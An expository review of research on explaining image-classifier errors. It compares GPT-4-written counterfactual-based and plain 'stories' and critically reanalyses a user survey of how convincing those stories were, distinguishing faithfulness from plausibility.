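# Can users tell a model's reasoning from a plausible story? User studies of counterfactual and plain explanations of AI errors

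## What an explanation of a classifier's error can claim

An image classifier is a model that assigns a photograph one label from a fixed set, such as "lighthouse" or "missile". Explainable AI (XAI) is the field of research that tries to give people reasons for such decisions. Researchers in the field pay a good deal of attention to errors, because knowing the reason for an error could help a developer decide what to repair and a user decide when to be wary. *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (Martens, Dams and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a classifier that labelled a photograph of a lighthouse on a cloudy day "missile".

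The paper contains two one-sentence stories about this mistake, both written by the language model GPT-4. According to the first, the long shape of the lighthouse against the sky resembled the silhouette of a missile. According to the second, a cloud near the lighthouse resembled the trail of a missile launch. Someone who has only the photograph has little basis for choosing between them, since missiles are long and thin and also leave trails. But the researchers also knew that blurring the cloud changed the classifier's label to "lighthouse". That result, which neither story contains, favours the cloud story.

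### Counterfactual and causal explanations

The finding about the cloud is a counterfactual explanation, meaning a statement of a change to the input that would have changed the model's decision. Write f for the classifier, x for the photograph and f(x) for the label it receives. A counterfactual explanation then names a small change from x to some x′ such that

f(x′) ≠ f(x).

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, illustrate the idea with a refused loan. The applicant is told that she was refused because her income was £30,000, and that she would have got the loan if her income had been £45,000 and everything else had stayed the same. Ideally, the counterfactual is the x′ at the least distance d(x, x′) from the original x among all those that change the decision. Wachter et al. leave open how to measure that distance, and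 they accept that a single decision can have several useful counterfactuals. For example, the same applicant might also have got a loan by asking for a smaller sum.

For photographs, the smallest change is the wrong thing to look for if one counts pixels. Changes too faint for anyone to see, in extreme cases to a single pixel, can flip a label, as Vermeire and Martens (2020) point out in *Explainable Image Classification with Evidence Counterfactual*, and a change that nobody can see explains nothing to a person. They therefore divide the image I into segments, patches that a viewer could recognise as parts of the scene, and search for a set of segments E that meets two conditions:

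f(I ∖ E) ≠ f(I)

f(I ∖ E′) = f(I) for every smaller set E′ ⊂ E

Here I ∖ E is the image with the segments in E blurred or painted over. The first condition requires the label to change. The second makes E irreducible, meaning that removing only some of its segments would not change the label. In the lighthouse photograph, E contains one segment, the cloud, so the second condition holds automatically because the only smaller set is the empty one. For errors, Vermeire and Martens use a variant that requires the new label to be the correct one. The explanation then explains why the label was "missile" rather than "lighthouse", which is usually what a person wants to know. One of their examples is a beacon labelled "missile", with a patch of cloud as the explanation, apparently the same case that Martens and his later co-authors discussed.

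A causal explanation identifies a feature that led to the model's decision, but not what would have changed that decision. The first half of the loan example is a causal explanation, and adding the second half makes it counterfactual. A counterfactual can be tested by making the change and checking the new label. A causal claim can be true and still fail this test. If the cloud and the tower were each enough to produce the label "missile", blurring the cloud would not change the label, even though the cloud was one of the reasons for it.

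A story is a short account in ordinary language of why a model decided as it did. It can be based on a counterfactual explanation, a causal one, or only the writer's guess. GPT-4 wrote the cloud story from a counterfactual explanation but worded it as a causal one, saying that the classifier got the image wrong because the cloud resembled a trail. A reader can't tell from the story that anyone had blurred the cloud.

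The cloud story also goes beyond the evidence from the blurring. The changed label is evidence that the decision depended on that region, given the rest of the photograph, but it is not evidence about exhaust trails. The classifier's training photographs of missiles may have tended to have skies of a certain texture, in which case blurring the cloud could have had the same effect. Wachter and her co-authors say that a counterfactual describes how a decision depends on external facts but does not explain the model's internal logic. The revised version of *Tell Me a Story!* similarly concedes that narratives of this kind involve assumptions, as they do when a person writes them.

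The blurring does not refute the tower story either. Both features may have been necessary, in which case the cloud without the tower would not have produced "missile". The test was also not neutral between the two stories. Blurring removes detail but tends to leave large outlines recognisable, and Vermeire and Martens expect it to work less well where shapes and edges decide the label, so they suggest averaging out the pixels in such cases. In addition, a search for a change that yields the label "lighthouse" can hardly select the lighthouse for removal. The evidence therefore favours the cloud, but less strongly than it first appears to.

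### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two properties of an explanation that are easy to confuse. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process that produced the model's decision.

An explanation can be plausible or faithful without being both. If further tests showed that the tower's outline made no difference to the label, the tower story would be plausible but unfaithful. Judging by the blurring, the statement that the label depended on a particular patch of sky is faithful as far as it goes, but many people would think it a poor explanation because a patch of sky has no obvious connection with missiles. The cloud story supplies that connection by mentioning a launch trail, a detail that contributes most to making the story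 sound reasonable but has not been tested.

This is one reason to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, which Jacovi and Goldberg recommend for more general reasons. Any explanation short enough to read is an approximation and will be wrong somewhere. The cloud story might be right about the region but wrong about what it resembled.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not have needed the explanation. If so, a participant's rating always measures plausibility, however the question is worded. This seems right for participants who have only the photograph, the wrong label and a story, but it would be too strong if they could also see how the classifier labels altered photographs, which would give them some evidence about the model.

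People have a further difficulty with errors. Asked why a classifier labelled a lighthouse "missile", a person will look for something in the picture that looks like a missile to people, but the classifier's decision may not have depended on any such resemblance. Knowing the correct label does not help much either, and Jacovi and Goldberg want it kept out of tests of faithfulness because it draws attention to what the model should have done. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) note in *From Plausible to Actionable* that an incorrect decision can have an entirely faithful explanation, and that a convincing explanation can hide the fact that it is unfaithful. They study language models that explain their own answers, but both points also apply to explanations of how a classifier labels a photograph.

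Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) say in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* that the main obstacle to measuring faithfulness is the lack of true explanations to compare against. Researchers therefore have to use indirect tests, such as blurring a segment of an image, which rely on their own assumptions. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that altered inputs can affect a language model in ways unrelated to the feature being tested. Blurring part of an otherwise sharp photograph raises the same concern.

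### Four things a study can measure

A study that shows people explanations can record at least four things, but only the last two require comparison with the model.

**Convincingness** is the easiest measure to collect. Participants say whether a story persuades them, or which of two stories they prefer. This measures plausibility directly, which is useful when, for instance, the aim is to write explanations that people will bother to read. But a participant can rate a story highly without having taken in its content.

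**Comprehension** of the explanation's text is a stricter test, since answers can be wrong. The revised *Tell Me a Story!* includes comprehension questions about loan decisions, including one where participants pick the statement that matches the explanation in front of them. For the lighthouse, an equivalent question would be which object, according to the story, resembled a launch trail. A careful reader can answer this from the text alone, and would do equally well on a parallel question about the tower story, whichever of the two is true.

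A reader who fully understands an unfaithful explanation may be worse off than one who skims it. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which GPT-4 answered that it is hard to find a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, and explained that people in a Muslim-majority country do not commonly eat pork. Anyone who followed this explanation would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 gave the opposite one. The explanation was coherent and its facts about pork were correct, but it left the reader with a false expectation about the model.

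**Prediction** addresses that expectation. Simulatability is how well someone who has seen an explanation can predict the model's decisions on other or altered inputs. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, distinguish two ways of testing it. In forward simulation, participants predict the model's output for a new input. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, the model's output and an explanation, and then predict the output for an altered version of that input. The two lighthouse stories lead to different predictions for the same tower against a clear sky. A reader who accepts the tower story should expect "missile" again, while a reader who accepts the cloud story should expect "lighthouse".

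Chen and colleagues turn this into a score. Let h(x′) be the label that a reader infers for a new input x′, and let C\* be the set of new inputs for which the explanation supports some inference. (A photograph of a dog would fall outside C\*, since neither lighthouse story has any bearing on it.) The precision of the explanation is the share of inferences that match the model:

precision = (1/|C\*|) · Σ 1[h(x′) = f(x′)], summed over the x′ in C\*,

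where 1[·] counts one for a match and zero otherwise. An explanation that applied only to near copies of the original photograph could score perfectly and be of little use, so Chen and colleagues add a second measure, generality, for how varied the inputs in C\* are. Hase and Bansal deal with the same difficulty by making participants answer on every input.

Participants can predict a model's decisions well without using the explanation, and most of the safeguards in Hase and Bansal's design address this problem. They test people on inputs other than the explained ones, because explanations often reveal the answer, as both lighthouse stories do by including the word "missile". They measure how well participants predict before seeing any explanations, since people also learn from plain examples of the model's decisions. They also balance the test set between correct and incorrect decisions,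 so that a participant who ignores the model and names what is in each photograph gets only half the answers right. In an unbalanced set, that strategy would do well whenever the classifier was accurate. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) raises this last problem for language models that stand in for human participants. Like a person who recognizes a lighthouse, such a model may solve the classification task from prior knowledge, and its predictions can then agree with the classifier's without drawing on the explanation.

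Researchers disagree somewhat about how prediction relates to faithfulness. Chen and colleagues call simulatability a special case of faithfulness in which a human has to do the predicting. They point out that a faithful explanation need not be simulatable, since a full printout of a model's weights is perfectly faithful but almost nobody could predict anything from it. Jacovi and Goldberg are warier of inferring faithfulness from how well users perform. They imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the highlighted content words more sensible, trust the model more in those cases, and so do better at their task, even though the highlights have no connection with how the model reached its output.

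Their example concerns trust in the model's answers, but something similar can happen with predictions. Suppose slender towers and clouds always appear together in the test photographs, and the classifier responds only to the clouds. A participant who believes it responds to towers will then predict its answers as accurately as one who believes it responds to clouds. Accurate predictions favour one explanation over the other only when the test includes inputs for which the two lead to different predictions, such as a tower against a clear sky.

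**Discrimination** is the ability to tell a true explanation of a decision from a false one. Of the four, it comes closest to whether people can recognise a model's reasons. The participant with the tower story shows that good prediction does not guarantee discrimination. To measure it, researchers need explanations they have already checked against the model. If participants choose between one true and one false explanation, they will be right half the time by guessing. They can do better just by picking the more convincing one if the true explanations sound better, so the false explanations need to be about as plausible as the true ones.

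The lighthouse stories are reasonably plausible, but they have not yet been shown to be true, because blurring the cloud did not test whether the tower's shape also mattered. Someone would first have to change the tower's outline, leave the cloud alone, and see what label the classifier gave.

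## How the counterfactual and plain stories were made

Martens and colleagues had GPT-4 write two stories about each of six misclassified photographs. GPT-4 received the counterfactual explanation for the CFstory, but only a description of the photograph and the wrong label for the LLMstory. The cloud story about the lighthouse is a CFstory, and the tower story is an LLMstory.

### From photograph to counterfactual

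The photographs came from COCO, a Microsoft collection of 328,000 images with objects from 80 categories. The classifier was a Vision Transformer (ViT), a type of neural network, trained on another collection, ImageNet, to give each image exactly one of 1,000 labels. The researchers kept only photographs that the ViT mislabeled, because the counterfactual for a correct label is usually trivial. If the ViT labels a photograph of a dog "dog", the part that matters is obviously the dog.

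A second model, DETR, divided each photograph into regions and named each one from a list of 133 names covering both countable things, such as people, and backgrounds, such as sky. The researchers blurred regions and ran the ViT again. When the label changed, they had a counterfactual explanation, and they put the name of the blurred region in GPT-4's prompt. The names made this step automatic. Vermeire and Martens had grouped pixels by their values, which produces unnamed patches, so a person had to look at each patch and decide what it showed.

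The lighthouse photograph may not have gone through these steps. The researchers attribute its wrong label, in the introduction to the first version, to MobileNet V2, a different classifier that Vermeire and Martens used for their beacon example in 2020. If the patch of sky also dates from 2020, someone must have chosen the word "cloud" by hand. The other five photographs are probably better examples of how the pipeline works.

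### SEDC-T and SCAP

The two versions of *Tell Me a Story!* name different methods for finding the region. In the first, it is an adapted form of SEDC-T, the search that Vermeire and Martens designed for errors. Let t be the correct label and c the wrong one, and let p_t(E) and p_c(E) be the classifier's scores for them after blurring the set of segments E. SEDC-T first blurs each segment alone. If one of these changes produces t, the search is over. Otherwise the algorithm picks the set with the largest value of

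p_t(E) − p_c(E),

adds each remaining segment to it in turn, and tests the larger sets. It repeats this until some set satisfies

f(I ∖ E) = t

or time runs out. The search is greedy, meaning that it follows the most promising set instead of trying every combination, so it can miss a smaller explanation.

SEDC-T can also fail altogether. Vermeire and Martens ran it on 2,121 misclassified images, with a limit of 15 seconds each, and it reached the correct label for 86% of them. Many of the failures were photographs of a computer mouse that the classifier had labelled "desk" or "desktop computer". The photographs also showed the labelled object, so the label was arguably right. When the researchers removed everything except the mouse from one photograph, the classifier labelled it "fly".

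In the revised version, Martens and colleagues say that they used SCAP (Semantic Counterfactuals for Accurate Picture explanations). This is the method of Hinns and Martens (2024), in *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables*. As they apply it, SCAP edits one named segment s at a time and reports every segment for which

f(I ∖ {s}) ≠ f(I).

Any new label will do, whether or not it is the correct one.

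Both versions report the same survey, and the stories that appear in both have almost identical wording, so the researchers seem to have changed how they described the method rather than the experiment. *Multi-Modal Counterfactual Explanations for Image Classification* (Dams, Hinns and Martens, 2023) describes blurring named segments one by one and looking for any change of label, so the "adapted" SEDC-T may already have been close to SCAP.

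The prompt for a CFstory included the claim that removing the region led to the correct label. SEDC-T guarantees this, but SCAP does not. Blurring the rider in the skateboard photograph could have changed "unicycle" to another wrong label. The first version's table lists the original label and the blurred region for all six images, but not the label after blurring.

In an example from Vermeire and Martens, the explanation changed with the required label. Their classifier labelled a photograph of a man "military uniform". When they accepted any other label, the search picked out his name tag, medal ribbons, bow tie and neck, and the label became "mask". When they required the label "suit", the search picked out the name tag, ribbons and buttons, but not the neck. Both explanations are correct, but the first explains why the label was "military uniform" rather than anything else, and the second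 why it was "military uniform" rather than "suit".

### The two prompts

In both conditions, GPT-4 first had to describe the photograph in at most two sentences, using SceneXplain, a plug-in that converts images to text. It then received one of two requests for a story.

| Content of the request | CFstory | LLMstory |
|---|---|---|
| The wrong label | Yes | Yes |
| What a counterfactual explanation is | Yes | No |
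| The region whose removal changed the label | Yes | No |
| The correct label | Yes | No |
| The question | Why this region is responsible for the error, and why such a pattern might appear | Why the error would have happened |
| Length of the answer | One sentence | One sentence |

The requests differ in more than the counterfactual. Only the first includes the correct label, although for the lighthouse, GPT-4's own description already contained the label. The first also calls for a general pattern linking the region to the label, which may lead GPT-4 to give a different kind of answer even about the same feature.

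For the lighthouse, the descriptions differed as well. GPT-4 described a lighthouse on a cloudy day with a clock tower in the background before writing the CFstory, and a lighthouse surrounded by clouds and a person flying a kite before writing the LLMstory. At least one description left something out or included something that wasn't there. A difference between the two stories could therefore come from the counterfactual, the question or the description, and one pair of stories isn't enough to tell which.

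The researchers used GPT-4's first response in each case, so they could not have picked an unusually good CFstory or an unusually poor LLMstory.

### Three pairs of stories

For the lighthouse, the counterfactual changed the object in the story from the tower to the cloud. The other pairs differ in less obvious ways.

The ViT labelled a photograph of a skateboarder "unicycle", and the counterfactual was "person". In the LLMstory, the reasons are that only one wheel was visible and that the skateboarder's body position resembled a unicycle rider's. In the CFstory, the reason is that the photograph shows a person in a dynamic pose, and unicycle performances involve similar balance and movement. GPT-4 had therefore already mentioned the rider without the counterfactual, and the main change was that the CFstory omitted the wheel. As with the tower, though, the blurring does not rule out that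 the wheel also mattered. If the classifier needed both wheel and rider, the LLMstory is more complete.

The ViT labelled the third photograph, of aeroplanes in flight, "goose". The counterfactual was "sky". In the LLMstory, the ViT made this error because the aeroplanes' formation and silhouettes resembled geese. In the CFstory, it made the error because a clear blue sky is a common background for flying birds, which created a misleading correlation. The counterfactual changed the kind of reason given, from a resemblance between objects to an association between a background and a label.

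This is the best of the three cases for supplying the counterfactual. Someone who looks at aeroplanes in formation will easily think of geese in formation and may never consider the sky, yet classifiers do learn to rely on backgrounds. Hinns and Martens trained a network to recognise actions from photographs in which, for example, all the climbing took place on rock walls. It labelled 99.43% of the training images correctly, but only 21.41% of a test set with different settings, such as indoor climbing walls. The CFstory about the aeroplanes therefore describes a type of error that does occur, though this doesn't show that it occurred in this photograph.

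### What the researchers tested and what GPT-4 added

A CFstory contains one observation about the classifier and one guess. In this example, the observation is that the label changed after the blurring, and the guess is that the cloud "might resemble the trail of a missile launch". GPT-4 had no access to the classifier's scores, internal workings or training images, so it could base the guess only on its general knowledge of missiles and clouds.

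GPT-4 may not have had much information about this cloud either. The CFstory mentions the cloud's "shape and position in relation to the lighthouse", but the description GPT-4 had just given says only that the day was cloudy. The plug-in may have passed on more detail than GPT-4 repeated. But GPT-4 was working from text, and it could have written a sentence that sounds like an observation of the picture using only the words "cloud", "lighthouse" and "missile". In the revised version, the researchers suggest that a language model able to take images directly would remove the need for SceneXplain. Such a model could check whether the cloud looks like a launch trail, but it would still have to guess whether the classifier had responded to that likeness.

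The word "might" in the story qualifies the resemblance, but the claim that this caused the error is stated without qualification. The word therefore does not separate what was observed from what was guessed.

The guessing is understandable, since the researchers asked GPT-4 to reason about why the region was responsible, which assumes that it was. If they had named a region that made no difference to the label, GPT-4 would probably have produced a reason for that one too. Another story suggests that the reason doesn't have to fit well. The ViT labelled a photograph of people on a vehicle "rickshaw", with "person" as the counterfactual. In the CFstory, GPT-4 wrote that people in some cultures pull rickshaws by hand, and then that the classifier may have associated rickshaws with a person on a wheeled vehicle. The explanation switches from pulling a vehicle to riding on one, but the sentence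 reads smoothly enough that the switch is easy to miss.

Martens and colleagues count a story as accurate if it includes the counterfactual. This criterion covers the observation but not the guess about the reason, so a story in which the cloud resembled a parachute would be just as accurate as the one GPT-4 wrote. Hinns and Martens similarly argue that counterfactuals are always faithful, because they are defined by a change in the model's own label. This is right about the observation, but it doesn't make the reason a writer adds faithful.

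The reasons could be tested, but each would need a different edit. Hinns and Martens gave each handwritten digit its own background colour and trained a network on the images. When they changed a background to the next digit's colour, the network's label changed every time. This showed that colour mattered. Blurring would not have shown it, because blurring a plain background leaves its colour unchanged. To test GPT-4's reason for the "goose" label, one could turn the blue sky grey and leave the aeroplanes alone. For the skateboarder, one would have to keep the person and change the pose.

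The claim that blue skies are common behind flying birds is about many photographs, so no single edit can settle it. The frequency tables of Hinns and Martens would help, because they count how often editing a region with a given name changes the label across a set of images. For the climbing photographs, rock accounted for 46.2% of the counterfactuals found. A similar table for images labelled "goose" would show whether the sky often matters to that label. In the first version, Martens and colleagues mention compiling such tables, but GPT-4's prompt contained only the result for one photograph.

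### What blurring can establish

The classifier certainly gave the altered image a different label, but concluding from this that it relied on the sky or on the person requires further assumptions about the regions and the blur.

DETR can only propose regions it has names for. Hinns and Martens note that models trained on the COCO names cannot detect a watermark, so they had to use a different segmentation model to study one. Dams and colleagues report that changing the segmentation model can affect the results. However, when Vermeire and Martens divided a photograph of a chihuahua in three different ways, the explanation pointed to the dog's nose each time. This was a single photograph, and a nose is small and distinctive, so the result may not carry over to a street scene with two people on a vehicle.

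The regions are also coarse. The counterfactual is "person" for four of the six photographs, counting one that the first version's table of stories lists as "sky", apparently by mistake. That photograph shows someone holding a remote control, and the ViT labelled it "blow dryer". The later tables and the revised version give "person", and the CFstory is about the person's posture or hand movement. The word "sky" was probably copied from the row above, for the aeroplanes, where it is correct.

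GPT-4 turned the same word, "person", into four different reasons: a unicyclist's balance, a rickshaw and its puller, the hand movement of someone drying their hair, and a footballer kicking or saving a ball. Blurring a whole person removes the face, clothes, limbs and pose together, so it can't show which of them mattered. Vermeire and Martens used patches fine enough to separate the medal ribbons of the man in uniform from his neck, whereas DETR would presumably have returned "person" for the whole figure. Blurring just the skateboarder's arms might have been enough, but the method can't blur part of a person. In the rickshaw example, GPT-4's LLMstory mentions two individuals, and the word "person" doesn't identify which of them the researchers blurred.

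The size of the blurred area may matter too. A person can fill much of a photograph, and blurring any area that large might change the label, particularly if the classifier's confidence in it was not very high. Blurring an equally large area elsewhere would be a simple way to check this.

Hinns and Martens expect blurring to have little effect on snow or still water and a large effect on fur, because it removes texture and some networks rely heavily on texture. They make this point about convolutional networks, an older design than the ViT, so it may apply less strongly here. If it does apply, a search by blurring will tend to find textured regions and miss smooth ones, regardless of which regions the classifier relied on.

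If the sky in the aeroplane photograph was as clear and blue as the CFstory describes, it would still be clear and blue after blurring, so the edit would not have removed the feature that GPT-4 gave as the reason. Something else must then have changed the label, perhaps faint detail in the sky or the edges of the aeroplanes. Blurring averages neighbouring pixels, so depending on how the researchers applied it, it could have smeared the aeroplanes' colours into the sky around them. GPT-4 could not have noticed this problem, because the prompt printed in the first version uses the word "removed", which the template in the revised version replaces with "blurred".

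Replacing a region with generated content avoids the blur but can introduce unintended changes. Hinns and Martens used an image generator to replace the water around boats with grass. In one picture, the generator also altered the faces of the people on board and added text on top of the grass. If the label changes after an edit like that, any of the three changes could be the cause.

Finally, more than one region may change the label. SCAP reports all of them, and Hinns and Martens suggest treating an image with many counterfactuals as particularly fragile and investigating it further. Martens and colleagues give one counterfactual for each photograph and put only that one in the prompt. It would be useful to know whether the skateboarder's label also changed from "unicycle" when they blurred the skateboard. If it did, the single wheel in the LLMstory would have the same kind of support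 as the rider in the CFstory.

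## What participants were asked and how they answered

Martens and colleagues tested the stories in a survey on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They wanted a general audience with no training in data science, and they offered a US$3 reward. For each of the six misclassified photographs, participants wrote their own story about the error and then compared it with one by GPT-4.

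### The task

About half the time, participants received the counterfactual explanation. For the lighthouse, they saw the photograph with the cloud marked and the label "missile". They also read that the model gave the image this label because of the cloud and would have labeled it correctly without the cloud. They then had to write "a plausible story of 1-2 sentences" about why the cloud may have led the AI model to label the image a missile. GPT-4 had nearly the same task when it wrote the CFstory.

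The rest of the time, participants saw only the photograph and the wrong label before writing their story. But in the paper's appendix, the example instruction for this version still includes the words "this cloud", although nothing before them mentions a cloud. This could be a copying error in the appendix. If participants saw the same wording, they learned which part of the lighthouse photograph mattered even without the counterfactual.

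Participants were also told to remember their story for the next question, so they probably couldn't see it while comparing the two. They then read GPT-4's story, which was introduced in the printed question only as an "alternate story", with no mention of a language model. They had to choose the more convincing story, and could answer "My own story", "Alternate story" or "The stories are similar".

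In the appendix example, the alternate story also depends on whether participants had the counterfactual. Participants with the counterfactual read the CFstory about the cloud, and participants without it read the LLMstory about the tower. The alternate stories could differ as much for other photographs. For the "blow dryer" error, the LLMstory was about the shape or colour of the white remote control, not the person holding it. For a baseball photograph labelled "soccer ball", it was about the ball, which was round and blurred by movement, and not about the player.

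### From 160 people to 492 responses

Martens and colleagues sent the survey to 160 people. Of these, 38 did not complete it and another 22 failed an attention check, a question meant to catch people who answer without reading. This left 100 participants.

The researchers then removed 18 more people who they thought had not understood the task. Some had described what was in the photograph without telling a story about the error, and others had explained how AI models work in general. The researchers also removed people who wrote only that the model was "just" or "simply" wrong, and people who typed random words to get the reward.

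That left 82 participants with six responses each, or 492 in total. Participants had the counterfactual for 236 of these responses and not for the other 256.

The survey software seems to have assigned the counterfactual separately in each round, so the same person could have had it for the skateboarder but not for the aeroplanes. The researchers write that half of the respondents received the counterfactual, which suggests that each person had it in every round or not at all. But each person would then have contributed six responses to one group, and 236 is not a multiple of six. The number of responses with the counterfactual also varies between photographs, from 36 to 42.

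### Which story participants found more convincing

For the main result, Martens and colleagues combined two of the three answers. They counted the generated story as at least as convincing as the participant's own if the participant chose either the alternate story or "the stories are similar". By this count, the CFstories were at least as convincing in 75.4% of the 236 responses with the counterfactual, and the LLMstories in 66.8% of the 256 responses without it. The figure for all 492 responses was 70.9%.

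The researchers tested each percentage against 50%, using a one-tailed test of a proportion. This gives the probability of a result at least as high as the observed one if the true share were 50%. With n responses and an observed share p̂, the usual test statistic is

z = (p̂ − 0.5) / √(0.25/n).

For the lighthouse, 24 of the 36 participants given the counterfactual found the CFstory at least as convincing as their own. This gives z = 2 and a p-value of about 0.023, which matches the published figure. All three overall percentages were significantly above 50% at the 1% level. Martens and colleagues did not report a test of the difference between 75.4% and 66.8%.

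They gave separate results for each photograph only for the responses with the counterfactual:

| Photograph (wrong label) | Responses | Own story | Similar | CFstory | CFstory at least as convincing | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighthouse ("missile") | 36 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 66.7% | 0.0228 |
| Skateboarder ("unicycle") | 41 | 9.8% | 29.3% | 61.0% | 90.2% | 0.0000 |
| People on a vehicle ("rickshaw") | 42 | 42.9% | 26.2% | 31.0% | 57.1% | 0.1773 |
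| Aeroplanes ("goose") | 37 | 32.4% | 29.7% | 37.8% | 67.6% | 0.0163 |
| Remote control ("blow dryer") | 40 | 17.5% | 57.5% | 25.0% | 82.5% | 0.0000 |
| Baseball ("soccer ball") | 40 | 12.5% | 42.5% | 45.0% | 87.5% | 0.0000 |

The researchers published only the percentages for the three answers and the p-values, but the response counts can be calculated from the percentages. For the skateboarder, for example, the percentages correspond to 4, 12 and 25 responses out of 41. Across all six photographs, participants preferred the CFstory in 92 responses, called the stories similar in 86, and preferred their own story in 58.

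The skateboarder's CFstory was the clear favourite. Martens and colleagues note that its main ideas, such as balance, position and the presence of a person, also appeared in the participants' own stories. For the remote control, the combined figure was high mostly because people called the stories similar, and only a quarter preferred the CFstory.

The rickshaw photograph was the only one for which more people preferred their own story than preferred the CFstory. The researchers do not suggest a reason, but the CFstory's switch from pulling to riding may have put some participants off. They write that more than half of the respondents found the CFstory at least as convincing as their own on every photograph except this one. However, their percentages for the rickshaw add up to about 57%, which is also more than half, though not significantly above 50%.

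### Time and keywords

Across all 492 responses, with and without the counterfactual, participants took an average of 68 seconds to write a story and 5 seconds to evaluate the generated one. The six CFstories are between 25 and 48 words long.

The researchers also checked how often participants' stories included the counterfactual, which was their criterion for an accurate story. They did this with a list of accepted words for each photograph:

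| Photograph | Counterfactual | Participants' stories with an accepted word | Accepted words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighthouse | Cloud | 83.3% | cloud, clouds |
| Skateboarder | Person | 87.8% | person, people, human, boy, man, leg |
| People on a vehicle | Person | 92.9% | person, people, human, lady, passenger, girl |
| Aeroplanes | Sky | 70.3% | cloud, sky |
| Remote control | Person | 65.0% | person, people, human, boy, man |
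| Baseball | Person | 77.5% | the same five as for the remote control |

Overall, 79.7% of participants' stories passed, compared with 100% of the CFstories. The researchers appear to have scored only the responses with the counterfactual, since the percentages match the numbers of those responses. Of these 236 stories, 188 contained an accepted word. The participants who failed had therefore just read which region the explanation picked out, but their stories contained none of the words listed for it.

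A story could pass while giving a different main reason. One participant thought the lighthouse's horizontal orientation made it look like a missile heading through clouds. This story contains the word "clouds", but the clouds are mainly what the missile flies through, not its trail.

### The researchers' interpretation

Martens and colleagues compared the generated stories with participants' own because users without CFstories have to come up with a story themselves. On this view, the difference between 68 seconds and 5 seconds is the time a generated story saves. They describe this in the abstract as a tenfold gain in the speed of creating a narrative, and in the conclusion as an order-of-magnitude gain in the time it takes to understand AI models. They also describe the difference between 79.7% and 100% accuracy as an improvement of about 20%, meaning percentage points.

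They conclude from the difference between 75.4% and 66.8% that people find an explanation more convincing when GPT-4 has used the counterfactual to write it. They consider LLMstories much worse than stories based on an explanation method, in both accuracy and convincingness. They also say their overall conclusion holds for each photograph, but acknowledge that the results vary.

The researchers also looked at the stories of participants who preferred their own. Many of these participants had accepted the counterfactual and added other features of the photograph. For the skateboarder, they wrote about both the wheels and the person's balance. For the aeroplanes, they mentioned the formation and the sky, which some thought looked like water. Other participants mentioned the umbrella and the second rider in the rickshaw photograph.

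For the lighthouse, one addition was its horizontal orientation, which participants also mentioned when they had no counterfactual. The lighthouse apparently lay on its side in the photograph, but neither of GPT-4's stories includes this detail.

Martens and colleagues suggest that people may have felt the answers with additional features were more comprehensive. They think these features do not make the answers better explanations of the error, and that the two kinds of story are objectively comparable in quality. They did not report testing whether any of the added features affected the classifier's label.

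The researchers conclude in the first version that generated stories "may provide the missing link in truly explaining and understanding AI predictions". They also base this on separate surveys about SHAPstories, which GPT-4 wrote from the output of SHAP, a method that divides a model's prediction score into a contribution from each input feature. They acknowledge that they did not survey experts in the fields where people might use such stories, and that they used only one language model. They still think similar results are possible in specialised areas such as credit scoring, and expect better language models to improve the results. They leave open how to state and check the assumptions that a story adds to an explanation.

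### The tabular experiment in the journal version

Martens and colleagues published the paper in *Decision Support Systems* in 2025, and its abstract includes a further result for CFstories. In an experiment with tabular data, meaning named features with values, such as a student's age and number of absences, over 78% of the general audience found the CFstories convincing.

A counterfactual is easier to put into words for this kind of data than for a photograph. In the first version, Martens and colleagues give the example of a model predicting that a student will fail mathematics. The prediction would change to a pass if the student had been absent for fewer than 10 days instead of 22, were single instead of in a relationship, and had not already failed two courses. GPT-4 could write a story about this student without having to identify anything in an image, but it would still have to guess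 at the model's reasons.

The abstract does not give the dataset, the number of participants or the wording of the question for the tabular experiment. The results suggest that the question differed from the one about photographs. For the photographs, the researchers report that more than 75% of respondents found CFstories "more or equally convincing as their own crafted stories". For the tabular data, they report only that people found the stories convincing, and don't mention a comparison with participants' own stories.

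The tabular question may have been similar to one in the 2023 survey about SHAPstories. In that survey, members of the general audience saw a table of features, the model's prediction and GPT-4's story, and were asked whether the story was a convincing interpretation of the prediction. They did not write their own story first. They answered yes in 93.2% of 132 responses. If the researchers reused this question, the 78% for tabular CFstories is more comparable with the 93.2% than with the 75.4% from the photographs, because a participant could find a story convincing and still prefer their own.

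## What the survey's numbers support

In the photograph survey, participants found GPT-4's story at least as convincing as their own in 75.4% of responses when it was a CFstory and in 66.8% when it was an LLMstory. Martens and colleagues conclude that CFstories are convincing, and more so than LLMstories. This section checks both conclusions using the percentages in the paper. Figures below are this report's own calculations unless described as published.

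### The problem with testing against 50%

The researchers tested each percentage against 50%, the chance rate for a choice between two stories. But participants had three possible answers, and two of them ("alternate story" and "the stories are similar") counted in GPT-4's favour, so someone clicking at random would favour GPT-4 66.7% of the time. The LLMstories' 66.8% corresponds to 171 of 256 responses, and random clicking would produce 170.7 on average.

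If people had answered the whole survey at random, a group of 256 responses would still have passed the test at the 1% level more than 99 times in 100. For example, the 36 participants given the counterfactual for the lighthouse chose each answer exactly 12 times, a perfectly even split, yet the published p-value is 0.0228.

The answers differ between photographs by more than random clicking would explain, and the researchers had removed people who failed the attention check or typed random words. But participants took only 5 seconds on average to evaluate a story, which is a little worrying. GPT-4's twelve stories are 20 to 48 words long. At an ordinary reading speed of about four words a second, 5 seconds is just enough to read the shortest, with no time left to compare it with a story from memory. Some people may have written their own story carefully and then chosen in a hurry.

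Two-thirds isn't the right benchmark either. A careful reader with no preference would probably answer "the stories are similar", and if everyone did so, GPT-4 would score 100%. Suppose that a share s of participants choose "similar" and the rest divide evenly between their own story and GPT-4's. GPT-4's score is then

s + (1 − s)/2 = (1 + s)/2.

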